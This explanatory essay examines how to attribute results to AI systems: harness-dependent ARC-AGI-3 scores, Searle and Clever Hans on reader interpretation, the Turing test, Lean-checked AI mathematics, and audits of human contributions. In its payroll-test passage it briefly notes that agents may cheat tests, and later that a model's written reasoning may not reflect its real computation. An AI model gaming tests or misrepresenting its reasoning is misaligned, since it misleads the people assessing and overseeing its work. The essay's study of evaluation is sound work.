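The lawyer who uses a language model every day gets answers within seconds, but unlike Otto, she doesn't accept them automatically, and she would be negligent if she did. She can't have endorsed them in the past either, since the model has only just produced them. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the model's answers are not among her beliefs until she accepts them. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would usually fail these conditions for similar reasons. Oddly, this means that the more carefully she checks the model, the less it belongs to her mind. A file of her own notes that the model only retrieves for her is much closer to Otto's notebook.

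The part of their argument about processing is more favorable to the model. If the lawyer compared two clauses mentally and spotted a contradiction, everyone would call that thinking, so by the parity principle the model's comparison is part of an extended process of thought. Adams and Aizawa would say that her use of the model can't turn its comparison into thinking. But the pencil joke works partly because a pencil does nothing like arithmetic on its own, whereas a model can find a contradiction, or even a proof, with no person working alongside it. An assessor therefore doesn't have to decide whose mind the model belongs to before asking whether it reasons.

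A person might also count as part of a computer system, for example if an agent sends a question to a human expert whenever it gets stuck and always uses her reply. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person can be part of another's mind, as when a wife remembers names for a husband who can't. They were writing about human minds, but their parity principle doesn't require a human at the centre, so on their view the expert could become part of the agent's extended system. On Adams and Aizawa's view, her thinking remains entirely hers, however often the agent consults her.

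Under either view, the assessor cannot credit the agent alone with the expert's answers. The score belongs to the agent and the expert together if the boundary includes her, and her answers are outside help if it doesn't. Licklider used the term "humanly extended machines" for systems in which the remaining people mostly do jobs that designers failed to automate, and he did not count them as symbiosis.

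### Two scores for one model

The choice between assessing a model alone and assessing it with its harness became very visible in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, reported two scores for it, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the assessor scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the system took, then squaring the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the system took 100, the system gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent, for that level. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game. A system that matches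 the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions as the human on those three levels, it scores 10 per cent.

The foundation ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps the model's visible replies from one move to the next, so the model can leave itself notes, but it discards private reasoning after each move. It also drops the oldest moves when the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features the model's maker designed for long tasks. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning between moves and replaces old material with a summary.

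The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cover six settings for how much effort the model puts into reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
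| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from rows with different effort settings. When the setting is the same, the difference between the harnesses is 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 at high, and across settings it ranges from about 36 to about 81. The Provider Adapter scored higher and also cost less. At max effort, the run cost about $17,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the Standard harness.

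Comparing two models' scores is misleading when the systems tested include different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement over Sol that an assessor can reasonably credit to the model.

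TNW's headline does not show that the Provider Adapter was playing the games, because good memory helps only a model that can work out how to play them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the company retained Sol's reasoning and summarised old material. This large gain still left Sol far below Astra, even though the foundation considers the public games easier than the ones it used for Astra's scores.

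Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to find out which feature matters most, using another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He changed the harness one step at a time on four games:

- With something close to the Standard harness, the average score was 9.
- Summarising old moves instead of dropping them raised it to 63.
- Taking out a sentence that invited the model to leave itself notes lowered it to 36.
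- Preserving the model's private reasoning, still without that sentence, raised it to 72.

These figures are rough. Lencevicius counted one run for each arrangement and game. When he repeated one of these runs, the same harness scored 58 the first time and 18 the second. He also chose games on which the Provider Adapter was known to help, and he changed the space allowed for summaries partway through.

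He got much firmer results from an artificial task in which a small OpenAI model needed a fact from earlier in the task. When the harness had dropped the fact, the model succeeded every time if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 attempts if it couldn't, which is about what guessing would give. In the games, much of what a player needs is also hard to recover, because the player worked it out several moves ago.

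The people who set the human baseline had no notepads, but they remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, and nobody treated this as outside help. Astra's preserved reasoning serves the same purpose. It is always available, and the model produced it and routinely draws on it, so it fits the conditions Clark and Chalmers illustrate with Otto much better than a chatbot's answers do for a lawyer. Even someone who agrees with Adams and Aizawa that a stored record doesn't think can accept that Astra wrote the record and used it.

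The foundation has a different reason for keeping the Standard harness. The harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, and the foundation believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that its models are trained and sold with retained reasoning and summaries, so a test without them doesn't resemble real use. Both positions are reasonable, because the Standard harness is better for comparing models and the Provider Adapter is better for predicting what a customer will get. The foundation now reports results from both.

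### Whose work is the harness?

People designed both harnesses, so it is fair to ask whether their work should count towards the machine's score. It plainly should not in the extreme case where the machine only copies people's play. The foundation released one such harness, which scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying moves that people had made.

Harnesses that contain strategies are harder cases. Before the launch, the foundation asked outside researchers to build harnesses using three of the games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three that the researchers had started from, so the example seems to show that the harness helped with some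 new games and not others.

One test is whether the design work contains knowledge of the task. A rule such as "try clicking the small tiles first" replaces some of the player's thinking, so it contributes in the same way as a hint from an operator. But preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about any game. An assessor can check for task knowledge by using the harness, unchanged, on work its designers didn't have in mind. The features in the Provider Adapter do well by this standard, since OpenAI already used them in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex.

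Another question is whether the model could have done the design work itself. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, argue that if an engineer has to redesign the software around a model for every new task, it is the engineer's understanding that improves. They had models write this software, called a harness, for ARC-AGI-3 with no human edits. Each model tried its harness on five games and revised it twice. The researchers then tested every version on twenty other games. Scores across the 27 runs ranged from zero to nearly perfect.

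Astra's self-built harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, so in its case human designers seem to have added little that the model couldn't supply. Claude Opus 5's self-built harnesses averaged about 40 after two revisions, but the same model scored 100 with Tycho, a harness that Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague had developed under human direction. They warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human direction, because the two projects also differed in how they chose the final version and in what information was available to the model. All the games were also public, so some models may have been trained on them.

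The models were much worse at judging their own improvements. Two revisions raised the average score on the other games by only 2.8 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 7.4. All 54 revisions changed the code, although the instructions allowed the models to leave it alone. Picking whichever version had done best on the five practice games would have raised the gain to 4.5 points, but this rule was devised after the results were known. People who build a harness may therefore contribute partly by knowing when to keep the old version.

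Where design work is stored doesn't settle who should get credit for it. The foundation notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into its model o1. It would be strange to count the same idea first as human help and later as machine intelligence merely because a company had moved it into the model. People's work on training a model is also design work, and assessors don't subtract it from the model's intelligence, just as they don't subtract a surgeon's education from her skill.

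The sensible policy is to treat general features such as memory as part of the machine, provided the assessor names the harness along with the model, and to treat task-specific strategies as a human contribution. Under that policy, Astra's 99.9 per cent is a machine's score, but it applies only to Astra with the Provider Adapter.

| Boundary | What the assessor holds fixed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
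| Model | The harness, instructions and tasks, which are the same for every model | Astra plays these games far better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both use the Standard harness |
| Model and harness | The tasks and the limits on actions, with no human help during the run | Astra with the Provider Adapter plays nearly all of these games at least as efficiently as the human baseline |
| Model, harness and operator | The tasks, the time allowed, and the operator or a group of similar operators | This lawyer, using this product, finds 95 per cent of the unusual clauses |
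| Organisation | The mix of cases and the standard for judging results | This firm misses fewer clauses than it did before it changed its software, staff and checks |

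## Separating the machine's output from the reader's interpretation

Wherever an assessor draws the system boundary, somebody still has to interpret the output. The law firm's software returns a string of characters, and a lawyer decides that the string identifies an unusual clause about rent. Some critics think the intelligence enters only at this last step, and that people see intelligence in a computer's output much as they see faces in clouds.

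The philosopher John Searle argued that nothing computes anything unless somebody interprets it as computing. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that users correct a machine's failings without noticing and then credit the machine with the result. Experimenters can check Collins's claim because it is about what people do, but no test of a particular computer could refute Searle's, which would apply to every possible computer.

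### Searle's wall

Searle's best-known argument is the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he went further and argued roughly as follows:

1. Computing means manipulating symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
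2. Physics describes voltages, and nothing in the physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1.
3. People decide which voltages to treat as which symbols.
4. So an object computes only relative to an observer, just as a tree stump is a seat only relative to someone who might sit on it.

Searle used the wall behind him as an example. He thought it contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the steps of WordStar, a word processor of the time, so the wall could be interpreted as running the program.

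In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied to a similar argument by Hilary Putnam that a program determines what would have happened with other inputs, as well as what did happen. If a writer types J, WordStar shows J, and if she had typed K, it would have shown K. An observer can match the movements of a wall's molecules to one WordStar session afterwards. But the molecules would not have moved differently if the writer had typed K, and no observer can change that by reinterpreting them.

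Causal structure limits the possible interpretations, though it doesn't always leave just one. Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage means "true", the gate computes "and". If a high voltage means "false", the same gate computes "or", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. But no consistent labelling makes the gate test whether its inputs differ.

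Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computing, one that mentioned causes, might exclude the wall, but he thought this missed the point because somebody still has to treat the voltages as symbols. The gate shows he was right that people choose the labels, but choosing a label takes very little work compared with reading a result off the wall. To get her shopping total from a wall, the shopper from the first section would have to add up the prices herself and then find molecules to match. Once she has learned to read a calculator's digits, she can use it to get sums she hasn't worked out.

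An assessor can therefore fix the interpretation before asking new questions. If the answers are consistently correct, the reader isn't supplying them. This doesn't settle whether the digits mean anything to the calculator, and Searle may well be right that they don't.

### Repairing the output and crediting the machine

A woman who is five feet nine converts her height on a calculator, gets 175.26 centimetres, and tells her doctor 175. She rounds the result because she knows that nobody measures people to a tenth of a millimetre, which is knowledge the calculator lacks. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins argued that people make repairs like this so easily that they don't notice them, and so they think the machine has done the whole job.

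A user who repairs the calculator's output hasn't done all the work, because the calculator still did the multiplication. To find out how much she did, an assessor can give the unrepaired output to a person or machine that takes it literally. Two old cases show how much difference this can make.

In the early 1900s, retired Berlin schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A panel of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. In one test, he and von Osten each whispered a number to the horse, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans usually got these sums wrong, although he was usually right when the questioner knew the answer. Hans also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner.

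Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly when the tapping began and straightened up, without realising it, when the count reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when they straightened up. Pfungst then took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while people thought of numbers, and found that he could often stop at the right number by watching them.

Admirers of the horse Clever Hans read his taps correctly, but they had unknowingly cued him when to stop. A chatbot user similarly influences the output if she already knows the answer and asks "Are you sure?" only when the chatbot gets it wrong.

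ELIZA, a program described in 1966 by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, produced output that people gave meaning to when they read it. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in the user's sentence and rephrasing the sentence as a reply. If a user typed that she was unhappy, it might ask how long she had been unhappy. If she had typed an invented word instead of "unhappy", the question would have been just as fluent.

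Weizenbaum had his program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem sensible while knowing nothing about the subject. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

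ELIZA is still evidence of how readers interpret a machine's output, because readers have changed less than machines have. But it shows very little about current language models, whose makers can test whether a reply depends on what the user's words mean.

### Crediting a machine with a person's editing

In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), Mao, Shi and colleagues told 306 people that a system called TransLingo would translate passages from English into Chinese and back. In fact, the researchers had prepared every passage in advance, using ChatGPT-4 to paraphrase the originals so that they were easy to read. For 138 of the participants, a researcher had then revised the paraphrases to restore lost content.

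In the half of the comparison that used simple stories, participants who saw the researcher's versions rated the translation higher (5.9 out of 7, against 5.3) and TransLingo as more intelligent (6.2 against 5.8). They could not have known that a person had made the improvements, so they credited the machine with them, much as Collins would expect.

The other passages came from the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Here the revision changed the text even more, raising the share of content words common to the original and the output from 14 to 45 per cent, yet the average quality rating was 5.2 for both versions. Participants could have compared the output with the original, which was beside it on the screen. The researchers suggest that participants may have relied on how easily the text read, but the study didn't measure this.

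Across the whole sample, people who thought the translation was better also thought the system was more intelligent. A quality rating one standard deviation higher went with an intelligence rating 0.77 standard deviations higher. Perceived intelligence was in turn associated with agency (standardised coefficient 0.65), defined as how well people thought TransLingo could understand, anticipate and plan.

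These coefficients don't show that good output causes people to see a mind behind it. Participants answered everything in one questionnaire, so any of their judgments could have influenced the others. The scales also overlap. Participants rated intelligence partly by whether TransLingo could provide a useful and accurate translation, which is close to rating quality again, and they rated agency partly by how smart it seemed. Even the comparison between the two versions is weaker than a proper experiment, because Mao and colleagues collected the data for each version in a different period and didn't assign people to versions at random.

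### What the remedies leave to people

In blind grading, the marker doesn't know whether a person or a machine wrote the answer. This keeps her hopes and prejudices about machines from affecting the grade, but it doesn't help her see mistakes. Readers of the *Meditations* output could notice that most of the original words were gone without knowing who had produced it. People still have to write the marking scheme and understand the subject. It also helps to have markers from outside the company that built the machine. OpenAI was confident about one of its first-batch answers to First Proof until experts pointed out that it was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

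Pfungst's remedy was to ask questions that the examiner couldn't answer. Open conjectures in mathematics meet this condition because no examiner has a proof to give away. An examiner can still hint at a promising direction, and someone has to check afterwards whether the answer is right.

A third remedy is to ask for a program and run it, because a computer will not skip over a missing bracket as a friendly reader skips over a missing word. Suppose a model writes a payroll program that pays the right amount in twenty test cases. That result doesn't depend on a reader's generosity, but it does depend on the person who chose the cases. If none of them includes an employee who left halfway through the month, the program may underpay every such employee and still pass. Agents may also find ways to cheat the tests, which complicates scoring.

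Formal proof checking removes more of the reader's judgement than any of these. A mathematician, or a model, writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean, the formal language that several projects in the first section used. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects any step that doesn't, even if a human reader could work out what the writer meant.

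The kernel could have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so one version can catch another's mistakes. As an example of how far people now rely on the kernel, the article reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said its checker had accepted the proof and expressed "full confidence" in the result.

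### The right proof of the wrong theorem

Lean's kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is what the writer wanted to prove. For example, it takes some work to prove that there is always a prime number between any whole number above 1 and its double. If someone leaves out the word "prime", the statement becomes trivial, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it.

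Real mistakes of this kind are harder to spot. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a statistics project. The intended theorem concerned something like a fair game, in which a player's expected winnings from each round are zero given what she knows before it. The Lean definition mistakenly treated the result of each round as known before the round began. If she knows a result in advance and its expected value is zero, the result must be zero. So the formal theorem covered only games in which nobody wins or loses anything. Because the mistake was in a definition that the theorem relied on, someone reading only the theorem could easily have missed it.

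Lean files can also contain a placeholder called "sorry", which stands in for an unwritten proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a project can compile even though its main theorem depends on an earlier result with such a gap. Software can search for the placeholder, but checking whether a Lean statement means what a paper claims is harder because someone has to understand both.

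### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results, and the company selected them from its attempts at about 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs.

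Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign, but only if someone had written that step in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician who described OpenAI's earlier prompt as scaffolding, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

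Even when a result has a Lean version, readers still have to work out what the formal statement means. Qiu and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's own collection, a manuscript that requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, which is a shape built from triangles, edges and points. The Lean version has no such requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes. Leaving out a requirement can make a theorem stronger or weaker, and the kernel accepts both kinds. The formal version claims more than the paper if the missing requirement restricts the objects that the theorem applies to, but less if it describes an object that the theorem is meant to produce, as with the missing "prime".

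A Lean proof can also differ from the proof in the paper, even when it proves the right statement. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two don't correspond. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but the Lean check doesn't assure readers that the paper's argument is correct.

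Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a person or a model translating a particular theorem correctly and showing that the translation is right.

Outside review of the October release was still patchy in late November. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) records, for many of the families, whether the Lean statement is faithful to the manuscript. The reviewers judged several statements faithful, but for one family the code they first examined covered only a symmetric special case. They based these judgments on reading the files and did not compile them.

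Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects to measure the form of their proofs. A proof gets shorter if its writer proves a repeated piece once and then reuses it. Such reuse had achieved 31 per cent of the possible shortening in OpenAI's proofs, compared with 73 per cent in Lean's main library, which people built. The repetition doesn't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof, but it makes the proof harder for people to learn from.

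Some results had no check of either kind. The release includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said it had simplified his work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a late-November Financial Times article.

Models can help to compare statements with papers, but they aren't yet reliable enough to do it alone. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 pairs of informal and formal statements from 18 Lean projects, and judged that 110 didn't match. They were looking for discrepancies, so this proportion isn't an error rate for Lean projects. The best of six models classified 83 per cent of the pairs correctly. That figure should be treated with caution, because another model, GPT-6 Astra, supplied the reference answers and a person reviewed only the cases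 where its answer was uncertain.

A more promising approach is to reduce how much a person has to check. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes software that lists each hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper. In one case, the Lean code ran to about 26,000 lines, but the author could confirm the assumptions one at a time without reading any of the proofs. The same approach helps with the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's library already defines in a few lines. A mathematician can check what those lines mean even though nobody can read the other 17 million lines.

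The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think all this misses what proofs are for. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's release, which they call industrial pollution. They are right that people must still decide whether a specification is the intended one, and that human attention is scarce. But their argument is mainly about what mathematicians understand, and a model can prove a theorem that nobody yet understands. An assessor can credit the model with the proof without crediting it with an explanation.

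### The Turing test

Most of these remedies are meant to reduce the reader's influence, but Turing's imitation game uses the reader's verdict as the result. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Unlike ELIZA's users, the interrogator is trying to identify the machine, so she has much less reason to read sense into its mistakes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a controlled version of the Turing test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. In some conditions, the researchers told the model to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet slang.

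| Machine | How often interrogators judged it to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, and so more often than the real people.

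People wrote the persona that roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score. By the standard in the previous section, the persona counts as their contribution, because it contains advice about how to win this particular game. The model still had to carry out that advice in unscripted conversations. These interrogators mistook ELIZA, a program with no grasp of the conversation, for a person 23 per cent of the time, which provides a useful baseline.

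The score also depends on who asks the questions. Five minutes with a student or an online volunteer is a weak test compared with an hour with an expert, and an assessor can't tell from the short test how the same model would do in the harder one. This kind of test measures whether a machine can pass for a person, so a highly intelligent machine might fail it by answering too quickly.

### Judging the process instead

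*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection to the Turing test, that it looks only at outputs. The paper argues that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising. A finished proof is a trace of that process, and a model trained on finished proofs might learn to produce more of them without going through a similar process.

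They call two systems weakly equivalent if their outputs match. Hard equivalence would require the same algorithm running on the same basic operations, which they think is too much to ask of a brain and a computer. They propose a standard in between, called strong equivalence, under which the systems share seven features:

- Generative trial and revision: making many attempts and improving them through failure.
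- Temporal extension: returning to the problem on different occasions and building on earlier attempts.
- Engagement with uncertainty: noticing that a problem is badly posed and not settling on an answer too soon.
- Feedback with the medium: changing course when the material, such as a proof or a canvas, resists.
- Value-laden framing: judging which problems and which moves are worth pursuing.
- Social and dialogical accountability: answering to other people's objections.
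- Formative dimension: changing through practice, so that the next problem looks different.

Richardson and colleagues rated nine kinds of AI system against this list. They concluded that all nine use trial and revision on at least some tasks, and that most of the kinds that use tools respond to feedback. None frames its own problem, because a person always supplies the objective. The ratings are the researchers' judgements about idealised types of system, not measurements of particular systems.

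They also propose tests, called process audits, that an assessor could give to both people and machines. In one, the assessor poses a question that lacks the information needed to answer it and scores whether the solver notices. In another, the assessor introduces new information halfway through. In a third, the assessor disputes the solver's answer to see whether it engages with the objection or just gives in. In the last, the assessor gives the solver a related problem in a later session. A solver could score higher than another that gave a better answer.

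That last consequence will strike many people as absurd. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and doesn't much care how many wrong ones the doctor considered first. Turing made a related point in 1950. He accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He thought this objection to his imitation game needn't worry anyone if a machine could play the game well.

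The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known reason for looking beyond outputs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length and looks up the next line. It would pass the Turing test, but all the intelligence would belong to the programmers who wrote the replies. No one could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations, but the example shows that a machine could in principle give the right outputs without being intelligent.

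An assessor can learn a good deal about a real system's process by asking for more outputs. Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but other researchers found that it often still did so when they removed the instructions or made them misleading. This suggests that it wasn't using the instructions the way people do. The researchers found this by changing the input and looking at the output, as most of the proposed audits do.

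Reading a record of the process also requires interpretation. A model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer, as Richardson and colleagues stress, so a reader has to decide whether the model really revised its view or only wrote that it had. Their rules are also open to dispute. They don't credit a system with temporal extension if it relies on notes that it reads back, whereas Clark and Chalmers would count Otto's notebook as part of his memory.

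The features are still worth recording, particularly when an assessor wants to know how a system will handle a badly posed question or an unexpected setback. But most published results come without this record. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of its 372 families of mathematical results, and that it had abridged those summaries.

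## Counting the human work behind a single result

When a company announces that its AI made a discovery, it rarely publishes a full record of what people did before, during and after the run. An assessor can work out much of what is missing with a contribution audit, which means going through the work in order and asking, at each step, what a person may have contributed, what record would show it, and whether the system still succeeds without that contribution.

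| Entry | What a person may have done | Record that would show it | How to rerun without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Picked a question that looked important or solvable | A dated list of every problem tried | Let an outsider choose, or draw problems at random from a published list |
| Framing it | Made a vague question precise, or said which answer to look for | Drafts of the task and the first prompt | Use the question's original wording |
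| Supplying background | Chose papers, data or examples | The files and search tools the system could use, and its training data | Replace the chosen material with a general library |
| Giving hints | Suggested a method or warned of a dead end | Every message sent during the run, as well as the prompt | Send the task and nothing else |
| Selecting among attempts | Kept the best of many outputs | A log of all attempts, including abandoned ones | Take the first output, or let a program choose by a rule fixed beforehand |
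| Correcting | Pointed out or repaired a mistake | Each version of the output, with the author of each change | Score the output before anyone corrects it |
| Verifying | Decided that the result was right | Test results, proof files and reviewers' reports | Use a program or independent reviewers |
| Writing up | Explained the result and why it matters | Drafts and their editing history | Grade the system's own text |

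Somebody or something has to choose the problem, so an assessor can only change who or what chooses. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes an observer who says two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, have since solved one of the ten in ordinary chats. This suggests that asking the right question was a large part of the achievement, at least for that problem. The evidence is limited, though, because anyone who asked after the announcement already knew that a model could solve the problem.

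Some kinds of human work are easier to vary than others. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that three other models or settings solved the same problem once a general-purpose harness was available. The first success is therefore less likely to have depended on something special about how people set up the original run.

A single failed rerun without a hint is weak evidence that the hint was needed, since a system that succeeds half the time with the hint also fails half the time with it. Removing one contribution at a time can mislead if two of them overlap, as when Licklider's man and computer both retrieved the same precedents, because removing either one may leave the result unchanged. The Shapley value, a formula for dividing credit among contributors, accounts for such overlaps, but calculating it requires a result for every combination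 of contributors.

### Achievement and attribution

"The AI did it" is a claim both about how good a result is and about where it came from. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, call these achievement and attribution. Achievement covers the scientific outcome and the computing, human time and effort it took, including unreported repairs. Attribution is about how much a particular way of organising the work changed those things.

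If a team adds a critic that reviews an agent's work and the results improve, the critic may have caught mistakes, or the improvement may have come from using more computing. To find out which, the team should compare runs with and without the critic, using the same model and the same total computing budget, including what the critic uses.

The same comparison works for an audit, with a person's hint or correction in place of the critic. Attribution in this sense doesn't determine who is named as the discoverer. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet tested their framework on real research.

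They also ask how strong the evidence is, which they call assurance. Their example is A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose developers reported that it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted. Critics disputed both what the laboratory had made and whether it was new. In a later correction, the developers said the compounds were new to the laboratory's prediction platform, though not necessarily to science. Their manual reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 syntheses still in the count. An assessor should settle points like these before deciding who deserves credit for the discoveries.

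### How much selection can do

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.05, the chances are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, a company that makes 100 attempts can almost always say truthfully that its model solved the problem, even though a customer who tries once has a 95% chance of failing.

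A correct proof picked from 100 attempts is still fairly good evidence that the model had a real chance of finding it, because making k attempts multiplies the chance of success by at most k. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof in one attempt, 100 attempts raise that chance only to about one in ten thousand.

The formula also holds only if attempts don't all fail for the same reason. A model might instead solve 5 per cent of problems every time and the rest never. Its chance on a randomly chosen problem is still 5 per cent, but after one failure, 99 more attempts at that problem won't help.

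People also select among problems. A model with a 3 per cent chance of solving each of 1,000 problems will solve about 30 of them with one attempt at each. This makes the ten solutions OpenAI announced in August hard to judge. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems, but the company hadn't disclosed how many there were, what they cost, or how much human guidance the model received.

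A person's choice can be measured in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Someone who picks the one right answer out of n outputs supplies up to log₂(n) bits, which is 6 bits for 64 outputs and about 6.6 for 100. She supplies less if several outputs are right or if the model has already ranked them well. For example, if 5 of the 100 are right, finding one takes log₂(100/5), or about 4.3 bits.

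Bits measure how far a choice narrows the options, but a choice of only a few bits can take a lot of skill. An expert might need a month to find the one sound proof among 64, yet her choice would supply only 6 bits.

Small choices add up when a person makes them throughout a run. Someone who picks among four possible next steps 50 times supplies up to 100 bits of information, and could lead a model to a solution it would almost never reach alone. Choosing the best of 100 finished answers gives a person much less influence, so an assessor should worry more about steering during the run than about selection at the end.

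### When a program does the choosing

If a program tests all 100 outputs and returns one that passes, the machine does both the search and the check, so no person supplies those 6.6 bits. The 99.4 per cent is then a fair score for the model and checker together, as long as the assessor also reports the computation used for 100 attempts. People wrote the checker, but a general one, such as the kernel that checks Lean proofs, contains no hints about a particular problem.

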